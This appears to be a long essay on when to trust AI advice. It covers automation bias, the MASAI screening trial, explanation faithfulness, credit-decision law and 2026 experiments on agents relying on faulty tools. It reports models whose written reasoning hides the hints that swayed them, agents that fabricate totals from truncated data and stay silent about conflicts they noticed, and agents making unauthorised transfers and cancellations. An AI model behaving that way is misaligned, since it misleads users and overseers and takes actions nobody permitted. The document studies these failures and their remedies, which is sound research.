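Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

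The broadest summary of such experiments, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 of them and found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the system explained its advice made no clear difference. Most of these experiments used older systems, so the averages may not hold for current ones.

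Explanations did help in one set of experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, participants followed wrong advice less often. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on an X-ray shows which area affected the prediction, but a doctor still has to work out whether that area shows pneumonia. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people verify the advice. This fits the probability view, on which an explanation has to change the probability that the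 advice is right or make the advice easy to check.

### Tested accuracy with little explanation

If most explanations do so little to prevent mistakes, testing may be a better use of effort. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system for breast screening that gives radiologists very little explanation. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. The system also marked suspicious findings on the images, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

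*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and counted interval cancers, those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

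The trial's main aim was to show that screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it, which the researchers defined as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. It succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But that range includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, and AusDoc's headline overstates the result. Lund University also describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), a difference that could well be due to chance.

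There is stronger evidence that screening found more cancers in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues put sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the counts of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. About two-thirds of the difference in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 extra detections. The rest comes from there being 11 fewer missed cancers, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so longer follow-up is needed to tell how much the women benefited. AI clearly helped the radiologists, whose reading work fell by 44%.

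MASAI is good evidence that a hospital can rely on an unexplained score to decide whether a second radiologist should read a scan. It is not evidence that the hospital could do without radiologists, because at least one read every scan. The marks on the images may also have helped, since a radiologist can check a mark by looking at it. But the trial has an advantage over most tests of AI systems because it measured what happened when radiologists used the system. If some of them trusted low scores too much, as Dratsch's results suggest they might, the trial's figures already reflect the cancers they missed.

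Holm's Explanation View would require more than this before a doctor used the score. Alex John London argues against such requirements in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without a settled account of why it stabilises mood. In his view, theories of disease are often too incomplete or mistaken to justify a treatment, and it is better to test carefully whether the treatment works.

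A trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats supports his argument. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them, so doctors had a convincing explanation of why these drugs should save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

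London's argument works best for patients like those in the trials. A surgeon who knows that aspirin stops platelets from clumping can foresee that it will increase bleeding, even in an operation that nobody has studied. A breast-cancer score doesn't allow this kind of prediction, so a clinic with different X-ray machines or younger patients has to test the system again, and it may not realise that the difference matters. London's argument also can't be used to defend AI systems that have neither an explanation nor good evidence of accuracy, which are much more common than systems tested in a trial like MASAI.

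### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually led to the output. Faithful explanations of complex systems are hard to get. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes LIME, a program that explains another model's prediction. It changes the inputs slightly, observes how the prediction changes and fits a much simpler model to the results. LIME's explanation might be that a system diagnosed flu because the patient was sneezing and had a headache but no fatigue. But the original system doesn't use the simpler model, so the two can give different diagnoses for other patients. Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, points out that a completely faithful explanation would be the original model itself.

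A language model can write an explanation of its answer but may leave out what changed the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

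Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

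They also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A user who read the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of why the model had chosen it.

The rates depend on the hints and on how researchers score the reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary model from the same developer. Both R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

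A model can follow a hint of this kind without working anything out. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used more complicated hints that took models several steps to get an answer from, and the models' written reasoning nearly always showed them using the hint. So a model's written reasoning is probably a better guide to long calculations, which the model needs to write down, than to small influences such as a user's stated opinion.

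### What an unfaithful explanation is still worth

An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument, just as a scientist can prove a theorem she first believed because of a dream. If a model recommends a dose of 930 mg and explains that the patient weighs 62 kg and needs 15 mg per kilogram, the doctor can look up both figures and multiply them. She then has her own grounds for the dose, whether the model calculated it this way or copied it from another patient's notes.

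Most diagnoses are different because they depend on weighing all the evidence. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and cites fever, cough and a shadow on the X-ray. The doctor can confirm all three and still be misled if the model has left out swollen ankles and a history of heart disease. Checking the stated reasons can show that they are true, but not that they are a fair selection. If a hint made the model favour pneumonia, it may well have selected findings that fit. To check the explanation, the doctor has to look for what is missing, which can take as long as making the diagnosis herself.

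If an explanation doesn't disclose that a hint influenced the answer, the user can also mistake her own opinion for a second one. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that a patient has pneumonia and mentions this when she asks a model for its opinion. If the model would say "pneumonia" for 85% of patients who have it and 15% of those who don't, regardless of what she wrote, its agreement would raise the probability to about 93%. If it would agree with whatever she suggested, its agreement leaves the probability at 70%. The explanation may be the same in both cases, so she would do better to ask the question again without giving her own view.

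### What European law requires

An unfaithful explanation is less useful to the person affected by the decision. Suppose an applicant hears that a lender refused her because she had recently moved house. She may stay put for two years and apply again. If the real reason was the number of credit cards she holds, waiting won't have helped her, even if frequent moves do make people more likely to default.

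The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns an explanation that seems to have been unfaithful. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

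CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This rule probably wouldn't apply to a doctor who weighs a risk score against other evidence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the rule by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. According to the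 Court, it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, if the company told her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years, she would know which entry to check.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice's version is easier to understand but harder for her to verify. If a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court held that EU law does not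 allow such a blanket rule. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the judgment settles how to interpret the law and leaves the dispute to the Austrian courts.

### US rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, the reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". Lenders can't just cite internal policy or tell an applicant that her score was too low, according to the part of the rule quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum.

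These rules require less detail than the European judgment. The CFPB's sample forms for Regulation B allow a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still includes the statement that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the factor has to be the real one. Under the equivalent guidance in a parallel set of federal rules, also reproduced by CustomsMobile, lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't one they used.

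A lender may not know which factors an opaque system used. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders had to comply with the duty to give reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023 in a Federal Register notice (2025), which describes such guidance as generally non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the notice, the agency also commits to less enforcement. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

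The CFPB has since changed Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes liability for policies that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm does not list the duty to give reasons among the main changes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington seeks to strike down the rule.

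Neither body of law implies that a lender needs an explanation to be in a good enough epistemic position to act. A lender with a thoroughly tested model may know that an applicant is a bad risk and still owe her a reason. Similarly, a doctor must get a patient's consent however certain the diagnosis is. But giving reasons can improve decisions. The CFPB mentioned that notices let applicants correct lenders' mistakes, and an applicant often has information that the model lacks, such as that the unpaid bill on her file belongs to someone with the same name.

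### Whether stating a reason binds the speaker

Some philosophers think it is unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines, because people often can't give them either. Peters calls this the equal opacity argument and describes an experiment that its supporters cite. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

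Peters accepts that people often misidentify their reasons, but argues that when they state a reason, they commit themselves to it and often regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit. If a loan officer tells an applicant that he refused her because she had moved house recently, he will feel some pressure to treat other recent movers in the same way, and she can predict what he will do if she applies again in two years. LIME's explanation has no such effect on the model it describes. Peters adds that AI explanations may mislead people who assume that they work like human ones. He claims only that this self-regulation *sometimes* makes human decisions more transparent than those of AI systems, and leaves open whether AI systems are more accurate or trustworthy overall.

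This is a real difference, but it helps the next applicant more than the present one. If the loan officer actually refused her because of her accent, committing to a rule about moving house doesn't make his explanation true. It may even make the original prejudice harder to detect, since his later decisions will fit the reason he gave.

The contrast with machines is also less sharp for language models than for the systems Peters discusses. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so a reason it states can influence its later answers in the same conversation. That influence normally ends with the conversation and may not carry over to another applicant's case. A lender could make the commitment last by writing the stated reason into its lending policy and comparing the model's later decisions with it. The reason would then bind the lender in much the way Peters describes,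 as long as someone makes the comparison.

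## How AI agents treat tool and sub-agent outputs

In the experiments on explanations, people saw a system's advice and decided whether to follow it. When an orchestrating agent searches the web or gives part of its task to a sub-agent, the orchestrating agent decides whether to rely on the results, and the user may see only the final answer. Several experiments from 2026 measured what agents do when a tool or sub-agent returns something false or incomplete.

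### Planting false answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned. Agents answered 418 factual questions using a web search, and solved 300 arithmetic problems using a code executor, which runs a program the agent has written and returns what it prints. They also summarised scientific papers and novels using a sub-agent. The sub-agent returned five sentences about each document and never the source text, so its reports were unexplained outputs.

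Some planted errors were much easier to spot than others. Search results for the current German chancellor might give Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, or the invented name Teslan Fengrave, or "11", which answers a different question. A sub-agent summarizing the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, might report that the Transformer uses an older technique called convolution instead of attention, or it might give an accurate summary with one false claim added. The code executor multiplied or divided every number it printed by the same factor, and in half of the problems it also reversed their signs.

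The adoption rate is the share of cases where the agent received the planted error and its final answer contains it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the agent gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages across the 14 models.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
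| Web search | Invented name or impossible value | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The sub-agent's 40.1% is more serious than it looks, because any summary leaves things out. In a further round of tests on six of the models, the sub-agent's claim reached the final summary 68.1% of the time when it was true and 39.0% of the time when it was false. The models therefore repeated a false claim more than half as often as a true one in the same position.

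Models differed most in how often they adopted the code executor's errors. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the plausible ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3%. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, but gave the executor's false number for about half or more of the problems they could solve. No model avoided errors from all three tools, and even Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41.1% of the plausible search errors.

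Yang and colleagues repeated the search task on 90 questions with four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted plausible errors about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%. These rates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%. Still, the results show that the problem is not confined to small models.

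### Long documents and combined tools

Another test was closer to how people use sub-agents in practice. Agents answered a multiple-choice question about a long document that only the sub-agent had read. The sub-agent's report was eight to ten sentences long, and the researchers changed one decisive sentence to support a wrong option. Across seven models, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%.

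The first figure is hardly surprising, since the agent had almost no other information. The second is less alarming than it seems, because some of the "correct" answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses. The models averaged only 40.3% without the report, and random guessing among the four options would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of the questions. It is sensible for an agent to give up a guess when a reader of the document disagrees. The result mainly shows how much influence a sub-agent has when it alone has seen the source.

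Yang and colleagues also gave six models tasks that needed two tools. An agent had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. Agents got more than 98% of the answers right when both tools were accurate. When both returned errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8% with web search and a code executor.

These figures are close to what we would expect if agents adopted each error independently. Agents adopted 49.1% of the sub-agent's errors and 55.0% of the executor's, which would leave about 23% of answers free of both. The same calculation for the web search gives about 18%. So the second tool did little to help agents catch the first tool's mistakes, and the errors compounded.

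### Whether deferring was a mistake

Adoption rates alone don't establish overreliance, which is how Yang and colleagues describe their findings. In the test runs, the researchers deliberately made the tools wrong without warning the agents. In ordinary use, a code executor almost never misreports a result. Suppose one is right on 999 problems in 1,000, while an agent working alone is right on 853, the average for the 14 models. If their errors are independent, the two will disagree on about 148 problems, and the executor will be right on about 147 of them. An agent that always took the executor's answer would do very well in ordinary use and fail every problem in the experiment.

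Yang and colleagues accept that adoption is not enough and rely instead on the override rate, which covers questions they select by comparing the agent's unaided answers with the correct ones. The agent can't identify these questions itself, because a disagreement with the executor looks the same to it whether its own arithmetic is right or wrong.

Agents also deferred more where they had more reason to. They adopted 59.7% of the plausible search errors about facts that never change and 76.6% of those about facts that change quickly. If a model's information about who is chancellor is a year old, it ought to trust a search more than its memory. Agents accepted 55.4% of false claims about papers from after the models' training, compared with 24.0% for famous older papers.

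Deference is harder to defend when the facts are old and well known. Without help, all 14 models can correctly identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given planted search results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but did not orbit. Deference was still partly defensible here because the researchers had removed the right answer from all the search results.

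A tool's good record does not justify accepting an answer that makes no sense. However reliable a search engine is, "11" cannot be the name of a chancellor. Agents gave an answer that belonged to a different question 12.6% of the time, although some of these answers may have been less absurd, such as the wrong person's name in reply to a question about a person. Similarly, in the arithmetic task, a negative result for a positive number raised to a power had to be wrong. Across all the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 14.7% of the smaller errors when the executor reversed the sign and 56.3% when it did not. They were clearly not copying blindly, but they still accepted many errors that they could have caught without redoing the calculation.

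An agent that defers to a source because it is reliable should defer much less when told that the source is unreliable. Yang and colleagues attached a reliability score to every search result and told six models to take it into account. The models adopted 71.5% of the plausible errors when the score was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95, compared with 75.4% when there was no score. Using the words "low" and "high" instead made slightly more difference, with adoption rates of 70.3% and 74.9%. When the researchers added labels without telling the agents to consider them, the labels made no clear difference. Some insensitivity is understandable, because the scores came with no explanation and the agents had no better-rated result to use. But if the agents were weighing reliability as a careful person would, a score of 0.10 should have changed far more answers.

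How a false answer reached the models mattered most for arithmetic. With searches, six models adopted 75.4% of the plausible errors when they came from the tool, and 82.7% when the researchers placed the search results in the prompt as background. With arithmetic, the same models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers from the executor, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the conversation. The models could therefore usually reject these errors, but trusting the executor more may still have been rational, because a working executor is better at arithmetic than most users. The researchers also instructed agents that had an executor to use it to solve the problem, so some of them may have been following that instruction.

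### Conflicts that agents leave out of the answer

An agent can tell the user that it found a conflict even when it is right to prefer the tool's answer, but agents seldom did. Among the search and arithmetic answers that contained a planted error, 4.2% included a warning. Muse Glimmer wrote about two-thirds of these warnings, and the rate for the other 13 models was 1.5%. The instructions asked for a short final answer on the last line, but agents could still add a sentence above it.

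The agents' behaviour suggests that they often detected a problem. Nearly every model called the executor more often when it returned false numbers. Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning some models wrote before answering. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, gave the executor's false number in 528 runs with the smaller errors. The final stretch of their reasoning contained the correct number in 370 of those runs, but only 12 of the 528 answers warned the user.

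A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer, but that matters little here because the agent had already written the correct number and could have reported it. However, an agent may have mentioned the correct number only to reject it. Yang and colleagues also report that one model mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 88% of runs and the other in 96%, but those figures include remarks about rounding and formatting. For two GPT models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which mentioned the correct number in fewer than 1% of runs. Those models may have worked differently, or the summaries may have left the number out.

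The argument for deferring to the executor can also justify staying silent about a bare disagreement. If the executor is right in 147 disagreements out of 148, an agent that warned the user every time would nearly always raise a false alarm. But agents that suspected a fault could easily have tested the executor before deciding what to report. It changed every number it printed by the same factor, so an agent that asked it to print 1 would have seen at once that it was broken. After confirming the fault, the agent would have had no good reason to keep quiet.

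### Incomplete results and conflicting records

Tools can also mislead an agent by failing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and made one tool fail in each run. The agent might be denied access to a file, a server might time out, or a query might return only part of the data. In every task, the agent could still reach the right answer another way.

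In 2,100 such runs, agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time and admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time. In the other 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

Many of the agents counted as fabricating had faithfully used the data they received. In one case, a database held rows totaling $48,750 in revenue, but the tool returned only half of them, with no error message. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total for all rows. Truncated data of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file. When denied permission, agents usually admitted that they couldn't finish.

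The researchers checked whether the returned content was responsible by making the same call fail in three different ways.

| What the failed call returned | Right answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no sign of a fault | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

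Honest failures were about equally common in all three conditions, but agents found the right answer another way more often when the tool made clear that the data were missing. So a tool that reports its own failures can make an agent more successful as well as more honest, at least when there is another way to find the answer.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that whether an agent fabricates an answer depends more on the kind of fault than on the model. Their figures support this only weakly, because the kind of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so neither is a good predictor.

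An agent may also receive two results that contradict each other. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one pair, an agent had to confirm that a policy document was the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The records agreed in the first task, but in the second the file gave the year as 2024 and the official register gave it as 2025. An agent passed only if it completed the first task and either refused the second or asked for clarification.

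An agent that decided at random whether to act could pass at most 25% of the pairs. On the pairs with conflicting evidence, the models averaged 28%, their worst result on any of the eight kinds of problem. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of all pairs. In some tasks, the warning signs appeared only after the agent had begun to use its tools. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the tool result that should have stopped it but carried on, as the two Qwen models did when they had the correct number.

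Liu and colleagues also describe seven models that cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They report that, in a simulated bank, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that they lacked a tool to verify it.

An agent with several sub-agents also has to choose which of them to ask. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, found that swapping the sub-agents' model-family labels nearly tripled how often an orchestrating agent got a response from a sub-agent with a harmful goal. This is evidence that labels affect which sub-agent's report an agent gets, but not that an agent gives the same report more weight under a different label.

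### Success without an error message

A tool can work perfectly and still leave an agent with the false impression that its action was allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any properly formed request, whether or not the airline's policy allowed it. If an agent cancelled a ticket against policy, the tool raised no error and confirmed only that the cancellation had gone through, not that it was allowed.

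With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of the failures left the booking records in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The agent made these mistakes itself, and the tools had returned nothing false. But an agent that treats the absence of an error as a sign of success will miss most of these mistakes, and so will an operator who reads only the transcript.

In one task, the agent's mistake did come from accepting an unsupported claim. A customer lied about the time to get a cancellation that the policy prohibited. The booking database held the information needed to check the claim, but GPT-4o mini and a larger model, GPT-4.1, almost always failed the task when they had to apply the policy unaided.

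### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to be careful. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models and measured how often the models adopted plausible errors.

| Instruction to the agent | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you already know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If there is a conflict, make a different check | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
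| Tell the user about any conflict | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking agents to compare results with their own knowledge worked best for searches and summaries, but it made them less accurate when the tools were right. With correct search results, average accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of this loss came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy dropped by 19 points, probably because it stopped searching for many of the questions. Yang and colleagues prefer telling agents to make a different check, which barely affected accuracy when results were correct.

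Their experiment gave that instruction little chance to work, because a new search returned the same planted answer and a second call to the sub-agent returned the same summary word for word. This is like running a second potassium test on the same damaged blood sample. An agent could make a useful check only with the executor, by working out the answer itself or testing the tool, and the instruction reduced adoption the most in that case. If only one website or one sub-agent had been wrong, a second opinion might have helped much more.

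Training did not help much either. The best of the main methods trained three models on pairs of replies to the same false search result, favouring the reply that did not accept it. This reduced adoption by one to five percentage points, and only the largest reduction was clearly more than chance. Training on examples of successful searches raised one model's adoption rate by about 12 points. However, the training sets contained only a few hundred examples, so a developer with far more data might do better.

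Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models just after the executor's first reply. From this activity, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the agent had accepted a true number or a false one. The information needed to catch the error was therefore present in some form, but it was harder to use. When the researchers adjusted Qwen3-30B's activity in the direction associated with false results, the model adopted the false result on 45 of 100 problems, down from 58, but its correct answers rose only from 23 to 29. With the strongest adjustment, it got only 10 of the 100 problems right even when the executor was accurate.

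Kaynar and colleagues found that stopping agents from writing out their reasoning before each step raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the share of right answers stayed the same. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%. But this instruction had no effect on fabrication when data was truncated, presumably because an agent that hasn't detected the gap doesn't recognize that it is inventing anything.

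They then added a monitor. A second, stronger model watched for trouble once a tool had reported an error, and a program checked whether the figures in the final answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Fabrication fell to 10.8%, and the share of right answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs no error appeared, so the monitor never activated. An answer calculated from half the rows also passes the program's check, because it follows from what the tool returned.

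Reddy and colleagues used a short program to check each booking change an agent proposed against the booking database and the airline's rules, and to block prohibited changes before they were made. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost identical when they repeated the experiment with more runs. With these checks, agents passed all 16 attempts at the task with the lying customer, compared with at most one in 16 without them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

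Such checks can also be wrong. The one for cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, and it produced most of the benefit, but one for baggage was wrong in 40 of the 42 cases where it blocked a change. Similar checks brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced its rules. Checks also need a record to consult. A program can compare a cancellation with the booking database, but it can't check a sub-agent's description of the Transformer paper unless somebody gives it the paper.

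## What each view asks of an AI agent that delegates

In an invented case, a company tells an orchestrating agent to cut its storage costs. The agent sends a sub-agent to look through the company's database, and the sub-agent reports, without giving reasons, that nothing uses a table of old orders. The orchestrating agent has to decide whether to delete the table. Let p be the claim that nothing uses it. If p is true, deleting the table saves $300. If p is false, a program the company needs will stop working, and replacing the lost data will cost $60,000. The company has authorised the agent to delete any table that nothing uses, so the only question is whether the agent's epistemic position is good enough.

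### Whether the knowledge norm can apply to a model

If language models can't know anything, the sufficiency claim never permits the agent to act on p. The necessity claim then implies, absurdly, that the agent can never properly treat anything as a reason, even the fact that the table exists. So a defender of the norm has to show that models can know things or explain how else the norm applies to them.

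*Defining Knowledge* (2024) restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. The simplest comes from Crispin Sartwell, who held that knowledge is just true belief, though most philosophers would require more. The paper first counts a model as believing a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence, but then uses a stronger notion of belief in the definition of knowledge. Sartwell gives a reason to want a stronger notion when he says that nobody can hold a belief in isolation from related beliefs. If the agent were confident that nothing uses the table and equally confident that the monthly sales report reads from it, we would hesitate to say that it believed either.

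It is also unclear whether models have stable degrees of confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examined whether their confidence follows the evidence as probability theory says it should. Models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence, and irrelevant evidence made them less confident and less accurate. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, the usual tests may not measure them correctly. This uncertainty is a problem for the probability view if its threshold applies to the agent's own confidence. The company can avoid the problem by instead using a record of how often the sub-agent's reports turn out to be right.

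*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that models have only the kind of justification that reliabilists recognise. They reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but Hila thinks that knowledge also requires reflection. A reflective thinker understands the basis for a claim or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of its source. An orchestrating agent that recorded its sub-agents' mistakes and adjusted accordingly would come close to meeting the second condition. The models that Yang and colleagues tested would not, since they hardly responded to reliability scores.

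*The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes judging a model's outputs without deciding whether it has a mind. A model that gives a delivery date without access to the tracking data has made an unjustified assertion. On this approach, a model should state a claim only as firmly as its available evidence warrants.

We could extend this to action by reading the knowledge norm as a standard for designers, who should build an agent that acts on p only when a person with the same information would know p. This is close to Williamson's idea of doing what someone disposed to follow the norm would do. If the agent deletes a table that the company needed, its designer only has to decide whether to change the agent's instructions, not whether the deletion was justified or merely excused.

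A designer can't usefully tell an agent to delete a table only if the report is true, because the agent can judge whether it is true only from its evidence. Her instructions have to mention things the agent can detect, such as where a report came from and how often similar reports have been right. They also have to work across many cases. If the agent will act on 5,000 such reports and one in 50 is wrong, it will delete about 100 tables that somebody needs. So a designer who starts from the knowledge norm ends up choosing an acceptable rate of error, just as she would have if she had started from the probability view.

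### Three verdicts on the table

Suppose the agent can know p, or its designer applies the norm on its behalf. If the report gives it knowledge, the sufficiency claim allows it to reason from p to deleting the table without asking the sub-agent for reasons. Fantl and McGrath would add that a possible loss of $60,000 might prevent it from knowing p. If the company kept a backup, a mistake would do less harm, and the same report might be enough for knowledge.

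Now suppose that the company has checked 200 of the sub-agent's earlier reports that a table was unused, and found four of them wrong. Perhaps the agent is then like the man with the lottery ticket, and knows only that p is *probably* true. That would be awkward, because an agent whose company had never counted the mistakes might still know p, and so a company could give its agents more freedom by keeping worse records.

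Suppose the agent can run a $2 query that lists every program that uses the table. It obviously should. But if it already knows p, and everything it knows has probability 1, the query can only waste $2. Brown's surgeon case raises the same difficulty. Ichikawa's weaker norm permits the query, but it doesn't tell the agent whether it could have gone ahead without it.

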